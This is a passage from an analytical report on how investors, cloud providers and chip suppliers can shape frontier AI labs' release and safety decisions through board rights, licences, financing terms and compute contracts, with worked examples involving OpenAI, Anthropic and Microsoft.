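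A 2022 law bans TikTok from government devices if ByteDance or "an entity owned by" ByteDance provides it. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) that "owned" means a controlling stake, so the ban no longer applied. *Rescission of M-23-13* (Vought, 2026) lifted the ban on 10 August. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked this reading of "owned".

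The opinion's reading of the word is more reasonable than the mockery suggests, since few people would say that a small shareholder in Meta owns Meta. The opinion is weaker on the facts. It relies on a letter from the joint venture's lawyer to conclude that ByteDance's stake "makes no practical difference", and it does not discuss ByteDance's continuing ownership of the algorithm. It also describes the joint venture as wholly under American control, a few pages after naming MGX, from Abu Dhabi, as one of the three managing investors who could be said to own it.

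### Gulf money in frontier labs

MGX has also invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so MGX is hard to regard as an ordinary financial investor. CFIUS could still act on a minority stake only if the stake came with a right that made it reviewable.

Abu Dhabi's first large stake in Anthropic came from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had bought almost 8 percent of the lab before collapsing in 2022. In March 2024, FTX's administrators agreed to sell about two thirds of those shares for $884 million. The largest buyer, at about $500 million, was a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund. It bought roughly 3 percent of Anthropic, the same as Juniper's stake in Larch. The shares had no votes, so the committee has no power to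 review the purchase (the first row of the table) unless Mubadala also obtained information or a role in decisions.

CNBC reported that Anthropic would not accept Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds, although the law did not require it to refuse. But a lab can relax a limit it sets for itself. In July 2025 *WIRED* published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek money from the UAE and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators, and argued that Anthropic needed the region's capital to stay at the frontier. He wanted purely financial investments that carried no power over the company.

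Amodei also saw the weakness in this plan, writing that investors who might contribute to later rounds could gain some soft power and make it harder for Anthropic to refuse their requests. He proposed raising what the company could without conditions and holding firm if the funds asked for more. Its ability to hold firm depends on how badly it needs the next round. A CFIUS review would not help, since an investor needs no rights in the company to decline to invest again.

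By 2026 Gulf states had money in all three labs.

- **OpenAI:** MGX joined a $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024. OpenAI is also developing a large data centre in Abu Dhabi with G42, an Emirati technology company, so the same state is connected to both its funding and its compute.
- **Anthropic:** Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in September 2025, and MGX was one of the leaders of a $30 billion round in February 2026.
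- **xAI:** Qatar's fund and MGX joined a $20 billion round in January 2026. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a $3 billion investment the next month. SpaceX, another Musk company, had just bought xAI, so the investors' shares became shares in SpaceX.

These sums don't show how much influence the states have. Judging that would require seeing the investment agreements, especially any clauses on board observers, technical information and consultation. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, accuses Anthropic of a double standard for warning against authoritarian governments while Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's public arguments, but it is not evidence that Abu Dhabi has changed any decision at the lab.

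Anthropic's listing makes it easier for foreign states to invest but harder for them to gain power through votes. Any fund can now buy Class A shares on the Nasdaq, and CFIUS has no jurisdiction over a small passive purchase. But on general matters, the founders' share would carry more votes than all the Class A shares combined.

National security is also a narrower concern than safety governance. Suppose a friendly state's fund uses an observer seat to press a lab to release a model four months early. The committee could review the seat, but if the fund posed no risk of spying or passing technology to an adversary, the committee might well clear the seat, which would not help the lab's safety staff.

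CFIUS does not review American investors, whatever rights they hold. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia can buy shares in a lab, lend to it and supply its chips without the committee's involvement. The committee could object to a Gulf fund with 3 percent of a lab having a board observer, but not to an American cloud company having one, as Microsoft once did at OpenAI.

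## Reading an investor's board, consultation and information rights

Most of what outsiders know about the rights of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in frontier labs comes from company announcements and from competition authorities that demanded to see the contracts. Those rights are spread across several documents. A company's charter sets out how many votes each class of shares carries. Investor agreements usually cover board seats and access to information, and a side letter, which is a private agreement between the company and one investor, can add further rights. Cloud and licensing contracts can contain equally strong rights, even though they don't look like ownership documents.

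### Money, votes and board seats in venture contracts

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) studied how investors and founders divide these rights. They collected the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 young companies between 1986 and 1999, and recorded who was entitled to the money, the votes and the board seats. The contracts allotted each separately. Venture investors typically had a claim to about half of a company's value, founders to 30 percent, and employees and others to the remaining 20 percent. The table shows how often each side had a majority of the votes or board seats.

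| Who had a majority | Venture investors | Founders | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes, if managers met their targets and stayed | 53% | 24% | 24% |
| Votes, if they did not | 69% | 12% | 19% |
| Board seats, normally | 25% | 14% | 61% |
| Board seats, if the company did badly | 36% | 12% | 52% |

Investors who had most of the votes lacked a board majority at least half the time. Where neither side had a majority, directors whom both sides had agreed on often held the deciding votes.

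The table also shows that investors gained more control when a company did badly. One contract gave them voting control if earnings fell below an agreed level. In about 15 percent of the financings, they held back part of the promised money until the company met certain conditions. In 79 percent, they could demand their investment back, typically after five years. In about a third of those cases, a company that failed to pay had to hand over control of its board or let the investors sell the company.

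Clauses like these could penalize a lab for being careful. Suppose Pine, the cloud company from the earlier examples, may appoint a majority of Larch's board if Larch's annual revenue falls below $20 billion. Larch expects $21 billion, but delaying its new model by four months would reduce that to $19 billion. Larch's managers then have to consider that they could lose control of the company if they delay, even though Pine still owns only 9 percent and has no say over releases. It therefore helps to check investment agreements for rights that start only when the company misses a target.

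The study is a limited guide to AI labs because the median financing was $4.5 million, the 14 venture firms all had a relationship with the researchers, and the figures treat all the venture investors in a company as one holder. Venture firms also mainly want a financial return. In 95 percent of the financings, their special shares converted to ordinary shares if the company went public on good enough terms, so they gave up most of their control once the investment had succeeded. But a cloud company that supplies a lab and resells its models may want to keep its influence after the lab succeeds. It can also put its rights in a commercial contract, which a stock market listing would not normally end.

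### Matching each right to a decision

A clause may matter a lot for one safety decision and not at all for another, so it helps to test each right against a specific case. Here, Larch again wants to delay a model by four months.

| Pine's right | Typical wording | What Pine could do about the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Director | "may designate one director" | Vote against the delay if it reaches the board, or for a new chief executive |
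| Board observer | "may attend in a non-voting capacity" | Learn of the delay early and lobby the directors |
| Consultation right | "shall consult with the investor before" | Argue against the delay before Larch decides |
| Veto right | "without the prior written consent of" | Stop the delay, if the list of decisions covers it |
| Parity right | "no later than on any other service" | Insist on getting the model as soon as anyone else does |
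| Licence to the model | "including models not yet released" | Possibly release the model itself |

Veto rights need the most careful reading, because they can affect safety without mentioning it. If Pine must approve Larch's annual budget, it can block funding for a larger safety team. If Pine must approve new loans, it can stop Larch from borrowing enough to survive a long delay.

A director has to act in the company's interests, whoever nominated them, but an observer generally owes the company no such duty and can argue openly for the investor.

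### What the FTC's staff found

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the fullest public account of these rights at frontier labs. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they often wrote that "at least one" partnership included a particular term, without naming the companies.

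At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff noted that cloud companies differed in how much they had used these rights. Advance notice is valuable because it gives an investor time to object while the lab can still change the decision.

Microsoft gained an observer seat on OpenAI's board after the board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A spokesperson said Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its stakeholders. Those meetings are a weaker source of information than the observer seat, because managers choose what to present, while an observer hears the directors argue. Microsoft also had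 an earlier link to the board through Reid Hoffman, who was a director of both companies for more than three years until he left OpenAI's board in 2023. An overlap like this need not come from a contract, so a reader also has to check the directors' other positions.

The staff also found exclusivity and parity rights. At least one lab could not release a new model through its own API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach the model, before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not reserve substantially better models for its own service. Such a parity clause does not force a lab to release anything, but it makes a cautious release harder. A lab may want to start with its own customers, watch for misuse, and withdraw the model quickly if something goes wrong. Under the clause, the partner's customers must get the model at least as early.

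Cloud companies also learned a lot about the labs. In the FTC staff's examples, one cloud company saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and another could train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. In at least one partnership, employees of one company worked inside the other, and one respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. A foreign investor with this much access to secret technology could face a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS).

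This information helps an investor put pressure on a lab. If Pine sees Larch's revenue every week, it knows how much a delay is costing and when Larch will most need money. If it also has Larch's research, it needs Larch less. In November 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". A partner in that position can credibly threaten to walk away.

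In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the report but objected to its last part, on the partnerships' possible effects. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and advised readers to skip that part or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak agreed. Their objection to the predictions is reasonable, including the suggestion that the partnerships might leave other developers short of computing power. It does not affect the findings about contract terms, which Ferguson thought the public deserved to see.

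### The British test of material influence

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same three partnerships under merger law. It can act only if two companies have come under common ownership or control, and the lowest level of control it recognises is "material influence". The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) describes this as the ability to affect a company's policy in the marketplace, including its strategy and commercial aims. The influence can come from votes, board seats, supply contracts, consultancy or financial dependence. A lender might have material influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan unless the company followed a particular policy.

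The CMA may also ask whether a company has become less willing to pursue a strategy because it expects a conflict with the investor. This covers Larch shortening its delay without waiting for Pine to call.

The authority closed the Amazon–Anthropic case in September 2024 because the deal was below the size thresholds in UK merger law, so the outcome is little evidence of how much influence Amazon has. In November 2024 it decided that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. It closed the Microsoft case in March 2025 despite finding material influence, because that influence dated from 2019 and Microsoft had not since acquired full control. Merger law applies to changes in control, so an investor that gained its influence years ago may escape review.

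### Google's rights in Anthropic

Google had very little formal power over Anthropic in 2024. All its Anthropic shares were non-voting, its convertible notes could convert only into non-voting shares, and it had no right to appoint a director. Anthropic also told the CMA that, to its knowledge, no trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, had ever worked at Google.

A side letter gave Google the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's published decision omits the list of issues, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes model releases. The first version of the letter dates from October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. Even a regulator with legal powers found them by chance, so someone relying on press releases is unlikely to find similar rights.

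The authority accepted that consultation rights can be a means of influence, but gave several reasons for thinking that Google's did not amount to material influence:

- Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's.
- Internal documents did not show Anthropic deferring to Google. The two companies were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters.
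- Anthropic bought computing power from both Amazon and Google, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors.
- The compute, distribution and funding agreements did not require Google's consent to any course of action.

Other investors are a weaker check on one investor's influence over safety decisions than over commercial ones. Amazon would probably object if Google pressed Anthropic to use more of Google's chips. But both companies resell Claude and lose sales when Anthropic delays a model, so both could use their consultation rights to argue for an earlier release.

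The internal documents are better evidence, because the CMA read many of them and was looking for signs of influence. Even so, it was testing for influence over commercial policy, as in the Microsoft case. The most reassuring finding is that these agreements contained no consent requirement, so they gave Google no way to block a decision. The CMA limited its conclusion to the partnership "in its current form", and Google has since invested far more money in Anthropic.

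### Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology

Microsoft has a broad licence to use OpenAI's technology in its own products, which the CMA did not find any investor to have at Anthropic. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, the two companies agreed that its rights would not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. According to TechRadar, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI, and Microsoft, its largest investor, might then lose access to later models.

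The AGI clause was a poor safeguard, partly because nobody could be sure when it applied. Willison, a software developer who has traced its history, quotes a report that the companies' documents at one stage tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. A profit target has little to do with danger, since a model could help someone build a weapon long before it earned that much, and Microsoft's licence would still cover it.

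The companies have since rewritten the terms, as Microsoft announced in January 2025, October 2025 and April 2026.

| Subject | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Licensed through 2030 | Licensed through 2032, including models built after AGI | Licensed through 2032, but not exclusively |
| Research methods | Not listed separately | Licensed until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
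| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | Not mentioned |
| Where OpenAI may sell | API only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure | API only on Azure until AGI, with some exceptions | Any cloud, but normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves, up to a cap |

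The October 2025 agreement removed much of the protection in the old clause. If OpenAI declared AGI and the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its rights to the research methods but keep its rights to the models, including later ones, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with others. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it had to keep its models under limits on computing power that were far above what the leading models of the time required.

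The April 2026 amendment removed most of the remaining consequences of declaring AGI. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive and OpenAI can sell through any cloud, so AGI would not change either of these. Directions on Microsoft (2026) interprets the new terms as meaning that payments no longer stop when AGI is reached, and Verdict reports the same. If the October terms on research still apply, verified AGI would end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods early. A declaration would also lift the limits on computing power, so Microsoft would be freer to train large models with the OpenAI technology it still had.

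The change in payments may be good for safety, because a judgement about how powerful a system has become is more trustworthy if neither company's income depends on it. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI could save a great deal of money by declaring AGI, and Microsoft had the opposite interest.

Microsoft's rights have narrowed in other ways as OpenAI has grown, much as venture investors give up control of successful companies. But venture contracts usually set out these changes in advance, whereas OpenAI had to negotiate them.

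Two of the October terms also suggest that Microsoft's earlier rights had limited what OpenAI could release and to whom. Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, if they met certain criteria. OpenAI could also offer its API to US national security customers on any cloud. The older limit on open models can't have been a complete ban, since OpenAI had published two that August. Such restrictions can favour caution, because a lab can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. But they serve the investor's commercial interests, and will protect the public only when those interests match the public's.

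### Could Microsoft release a model that OpenAI had withheld?

Suppose OpenAI trains a model for public release, finds during testing that it is too dangerous, and decides not to release it. The published terms do not clearly stop Microsoft from offering the model to customers.

Microsoft appears to have rights to such a model. Under the October 2025 announcement, models "intended for internal deployment or research only" count as research, which Microsoft could use until 2030 or a verified AGI. A model that OpenAI meant to sell and then withheld might instead count as an ordinary model, licensed through 2032. Microsoft also kept its rights to model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and to the code for running models, and it has the data centres to run them.

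The announcements do not specify whether Microsoft's rights to unreleased models let it sell them or only use them internally. Microsoft's rights after AGI are subject to "appropriate" safety guardrails, but the announcements do not specify who decides what is appropriate. The guardrails could work as a veto for OpenAI if it decides, but they add little to Microsoft's own policies if Microsoft does.

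Microsoft would also have practical reasons to hold back. It would take the blame for any harm, OpenAI would probably sue, and the two companies would still have to work together for years. An open release against OpenAI's wishes therefore seems unlikely. But the licence could affect OpenAI's decision even if Microsoft never used it this way. Withholding a model loses OpenAI sales, and OpenAI has less reason to accept that loss if Microsoft can sell the same model.

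The closest precedent is the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft launched with GPT-4 in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model itself. *OpenAI warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* (Dixit, 2023) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching too early. The chatbot soon began giving strange answers, in one conversation telling a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. Microsoft then limited its responses. The episode shows that a licensee can release a model before the lab does and against the lab's advice. However, OpenAI seems only to have given a warning, so the episode is not evidence that Microsoft could have ignored a refusal.

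### The Deployment Safety Board and a test in India

The two companies did have a joint body for such decisions. Microsoft (2023), in its response to the British government before that year's AI Safety Summit, described a Deployment Safety Board whose procedures dated from 2021. The board was to review any model that reached agreed levels of ability, either before its first release or before the other company used it in a product. It had already reviewed GPT-4.

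Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less flattering account in a June 2024 *New York Times* article, which the NZ Herald republished. He had heard that Microsoft began testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and some OpenAI employees believed that it contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. Microsoft's spokesperson, Frank Shaw, disputed this at the time, saying that the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023.

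A book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey supports Kokotajlo on the main point. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. He had also assured them that the committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found out that it had approved only one.

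Other evidence confirms that Microsoft tested a chatbot in India but does not show which model it used. Fortune (2023) described an Indian user's complaint about the chatbot, dated November 2022, but had not authenticated the text. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had started testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". That is consistent with Shaw's denial for the first tests. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so Microsoft could have added it to a later test.

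The accounts against Microsoft are more detailed, but Kokotajlo's is second-hand, and Hagey's sources may have been some of the same OpenAI insiders. The test probably took place as they described. If it did, Microsoft could test an unreleased model on the public without the review both companies had agreed to, and suffer no apparent penalty.

To prevent unapproved tests, a joint board needs more than the right to review a model. The licence could make Microsoft's right to use a new model depend on the board's approval, so that testing without it would breach the contract. The voting rules also matter. If each company can block a release, Microsoft's presence can only make releases more cautious, but if a simple majority decides, Microsoft's members could side with OpenAI managers who want to launch and outvote the safety staff.

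The lab's directors also need to hear about breaches. Natasha McCauley, a director until November 2023, testified in May 2026 that the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it, the Piedmont Exedra reported. If directors rely on the chief executive to tell them what an investor has done, they can't object to a test he doesn't mention. The agreement could instead require Microsoft to report any public test of an unreleased model directly to the directors.

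## Measuring dependence on compute, cloud sales and supplier credit

Microsoft's rights at OpenAI came with its investment, but a supplier can have as much influence without owning any shares. A lab that has built its models around one provider's chips needs months to switch providers, and loses research time and sales in the meantime.

### The hold-up problem

Several companies compete to rent chips to Larch, the invented lab, before it chooses a supplier. Larch picks the cloud company Pine, and its engineers spend a year writing software for Pine's chips and moving data into Pine's data centres. Suppose that leaving would now cost Larch $600 million in new software, higher rent and lost sales. Pine can demand almost anything that costs Larch less than that, because Larch would lose more by leaving. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

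Pine would probably use its position to raise the rent, but it could also ask for an earlier release. Larch's cost of leaving limits what Pine can get. If Larch's managers think that releasing a model early would do more than $600 million of damage, they should leave.

Suppliers face the same problem in reverse. If Pine builds a data centre for Larch alone, Larch can threaten to leave unless Pine cuts the rent. Pine can protect itself with a minimum purchase commitment, in which Larch promises to pay a set sum whether or not it uses the service. A long contract at fixed prices also protects Larch.

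But no contract covers everything, so Pine may still decide which customers get its newest chips first, how quickly to repair a fault, and what to charge when the contract ends. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Following a cloud credit

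A cloud credit entitles its holder to use a provider's computing services, and a cloud company can give a lab credits instead of cash. Suppose Pine invests $3 billion in Larch, with $1 billion in cash and $2 billion in credits.

1. Larch gives Pine shares worth $3 billion.
2. Larch trains models on Pine's chips until the credits run out. Providing the service costs Pine $1.2 billion.
3. Pine may report up to $2 billion of cloud revenue, depending on how its accountants treat the credits.
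4. Larch's software now runs best on Pine's chips, so Larch stays and starts paying cash.

Pine has spent $2.2 billion on shares worth $3 billion and gained a customer that would find it hard to leave. Larch cannot pay salaries with the credits or spend them on another company's chips. If Larch stops training for safety reasons, it cannot use the credits to pay its other bills.

A cash investment can have a similar effect if the lab also promises to buy from the investor. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic's shares in April 2026 and offered up to $15 billion more. That same month, Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. Even if Amazon invests the full $20 billion, Anthropic will have promised to spend at least $5.50 with Amazon for every dollar it receives.

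Forlini calls such relationships circular, and money does flow from Amazon to Anthropic and back. But Amazon's investment is too small to cover the $110 billion, most of which will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

The chip maker Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash rent. Rijo found in the exhibits to the listing documents that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt every quarter. This supplier credit lets Anthropic use the chips now and pay years later, but it makes Broadcom both its lessor and its lender. Dina (2026) reports in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* that Anthropic acknowledged the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

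### A procedure for measuring dependence

To find out how much a lab depends on a supplier, an outsider needs to answer these questions:

- What share of the lab's compute does the supplier provide now? Computing power is a better measure than spending, because spending exaggerates the share of an expensive supplier.
- How much notice must the supplier give before it withdraws, and from what date can it give notice?
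- How long would the lab need to replace the compute, including the wait for chips and the work of adapting software?
- What must the lab pay even if it uses nothing?
- What share of the lab's sales passes through the supplier?
- How much has the supplier lent or promised, and what would allow it to charge more or hold money back?
- What would the supplier lose by carrying out a threat?

The answers on compute give a simple estimate of how much compute a developer would lose if a supplier cut it off. The developer would go without that supply for the replacement time minus the notice period, and the loss is the length of that gap multiplied by the supplier's share of the developer's compute.

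Suppose a second supplier, Spruce, provides 30 percent of Larch's compute and can leave on 90 days' notice. If Larch needs nine months to replace Spruce, it would go six months without that 30 percent and lose as much computing as it normally does in 1.8 months.

This assumes that all the new chips arrive at the end of the nine months. If they arrive at a steady rate, Larch has replaced a third of the missing compute by the time Spruce leaves. The shortfall then starts at 20 percent and shrinks to zero, which reduces the loss to 0.6 months of computing. A lab's delivery schedule can therefore matter as much as its notice period.

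Larch also has to decide which uses of compute to cut. If it normally splits its compute evenly between serving customers and research, and it keeps serving customers in full, the compute left for research, including safety testing, falls by 60 percent. If Larch cuts both uses equally and its annual revenue of $21 billion falls in proportion, it loses about $3.2 billion in revenue over six months.

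Suppose Spruce threatens to leave unless Larch drops a four-month safety delay. Keeping the delay would cost Larch $2 billion in lost sales if Spruce is bluffing and about $5.2 billion in total if Spruce leaves.

Larch should therefore consider what Spruce would lose by leaving. If Larch pays $400 million a month and Spruce would need two months to find another customer, Spruce would lose $800 million. An earlier release might bring Spruce far less than that, in which case Larch can probably ignore the threat. Judge Kolko applied this test to DHL and Astar. The threat is more credible if another customer is already waiting for the chips, or if Spruce wants them for its own models.

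### Anthropic's suppliers

With Anthropic's listing documents, we can answer many of these questions for a real lab. The figures below come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026), Zinner, and Cape Fear Advisors, who compared each contract's yearly value with the supplier's revenue.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | How Anthropic can leave early | Yearly value as a share of the supplier's revenue |
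|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix | 4.1% |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | 1.5% |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | After such a breach, or for capacity Microsoft has not delivered | 2.1% |
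| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, once a first period has ended | 63% |

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its Google or Amazon contract, it generally has to pay the difference. These contracts are part of about $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

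Elon Musk's SpaceX is the supplier that can most easily stop supplying Anthropic. It owns xAI and rents chips to Anthropic that might otherwise train xAI's Grok, a competitor to Claude. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the first deal, in May 2026, was worth nearly $45 billion over three years. Musk soon described it as a 180-day lease, after which either side could end it on 90 days' notice. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to Gizmodo. By October the companies had extended the arrangement to as much as $120.5 billion, with initial periods ending in January and March 2027.

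SpaceX probably already supplies a large part of Anthropic's compute. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term compute from a seller it did not name. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *Anthropic, Amended* that SpaceX's largest customer paid it $5.028 billion in the same quarter, and that Bloomberg had identified this customer as Anthropic.

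If that is right, SpaceX received about half of Anthropic's spending on compute. Its share of the computing power was smaller, because Anthropic pays significantly more for short-term compute than under its long contracts. If Anthropic paid SpaceX twice as much per unit as it paid under those contracts, SpaceX supplied about a third of the computing power, which is close to Spruce's share in the invented example.

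Anthropic expects to have all the SpaceX capacity in December 2026, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month. But Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX could take back the capacity under one agreement by early April 2027 and under the other by the end of May.

Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, but much of that capacity will come later. About $213.8 billion of its commitments can be ended early or depend on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or getting permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of this after September 2027. Its firm long-term commitments for the year to September 2027 total about $45.8 billion. Compute from SpaceX would cost $37 billion a year at full delivery, so replacing it at short notice would be a very large purchase even for Anthropic.

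Cloud companies also control a route to customers. Lichtenberg reported that sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023. Those sales came to about $14.6 billion. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale and can see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms on their platforms. A cloud company could put pressure on Anthropic by raising the fee or promoting its own models, without changing the supply of chips.

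The 44 percent covers three competing cloud providers, so it overstates what any one of them could take away. A customer who lost access through one could buy Claude through another or from Anthropic. Rijo (2026) explained in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* that Anthropic also signs contracts directly with customers who come through the clouds. It therefore knows who they are and could try to keep them. Some would still leave, especially those with a budget they can spend only with their cloud provider.

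### Which terms would penalise a safety pause?

A developer can pause by delaying a new model, which slows sales growth, or by withdrawing an existing one, which cuts sales at once. It can also pause training, which may not affect sales for months but leaves chips idle. Anthropic's contracts treat these cases differently.

| Term | If Anthropic delays a new model | If Anthropic pauses training |
|---|---|---|
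| Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | It owes the same sums out of lower sales | It may pay for compute it does not use |
| Google's financing, tied to revenue targets | Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses a target | No immediate effect |
| Amazon's financing, tied to compute milestones | Probably no effect | It could miss a milestone and the next $5 billion |
| Broadcom's notes, with a higher rate in a breach period | A higher rate only if lost sales lead to a breach | The same |
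| SpaceX's 90-day notice | No effect | It can cancel and save up to $3.1 billion a month |

The clearest penalty is in Google's financing of Anthropic. Under a March 2026 agreement, Google bought about $10 billion of shares and offered up to $20 billion more, which Anthropic can request until December 2030. Google may defer funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months falls short of a target.

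A cautious release schedule could trigger this term, even though the term doesn't mention safety. Anthropic has exceeded the targets so far, but it redacted them in the public version of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell by how much. Measuring revenue over twelve months reduces this risk. With otherwise steady sales, a pause that cut revenue by 20 percent for four months would reduce the twelve-month total by less than 7 percent.

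The amount available has also shrunk, because Google's share purchases at the listing reduce the facility dollar for dollar, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) explained. The $10 billion Google spent in November should therefore leave about $10 billion. Zinner adds that Google, like Amazon, can waive its own ownership cap. Anthropic therefore cannot count on the 14.99 percent ceiling to limit Google if the lab needs more money and Google wants more shares.

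Amazon's remaining $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute-capacity milestones. Anthropic also withheld the capacity figures. If a milestone depends on how much capacity Anthropic takes, Anthropic has a financial incentive to expand, and slowing its training for safety reasons would delay the money.

The Broadcom notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period". A $2 billion note left unpaid for five years, with interest compounding quarterly, would grow to about $3.1 billion at 9 percent and $3.8 billion at 13 percent. A long pause that left Anthropic unable to meet its obligations would be more likely to trigger the higher rate than delaying a model, which is not an obvious breach of a chip financing agreement.

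SpaceX's short notice period makes Anthropic dependent, but it would help in a pause. Once the initial periods end, Anthropic could cancel its most expensive compute and keep the cheaper long-term capacity. A fixed ten-year contract secures the chips but commits the lab to paying for them even when it thinks it should use fewer. A lab that wants to be free to stop needs some contracts it can end, preferably ones that require the supplier to give longer notice than the lab.

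The minimum payments are the most often cited source of pressure. Businesses that pay according to use provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic's compute bills are much less flexible. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company told investors it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet those bills.

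Anthropic's cash and available credit make this less of a concern in the short run. Sean put the commitments due in the year after 30 September 2026 at $69.8 billion. Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit before it raised any money from the listing. If a four-month delay cut sales by a fifth from their third-quarter rate, Anthropic would lose about $4.5 billion in revenue, or 3 percent of that total. With no revenue, it could still pay the year's commitments and have about $77 billion left before salaries and other costs.

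Anthropic can therefore afford a delay of several months. The commitments become a stronger argument against caution if a pause lasts longer or permanently loses customers to a competitor, because the company signed its compute contracts on the assumption that sales would keep growing.

### OpenAI's commitments

Most of OpenAI's compute commitments are to three companies. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed compute contracts at OpenAI. The Amazon figure below is AIStockWire's combined total for the two labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion.

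| Supplier | OpenAI's commitment | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | 41% |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | 34% |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | 19% |
| Others | About $42 billion | 6% |

These figures are rough. AIStockWire counts contracts at face value, including some that set only an upper limit. Its total for Anthropic is $671.5 billion, well below the $895.4 billion that Anthropic reported, so it may have missed some of OpenAI's commitments too.

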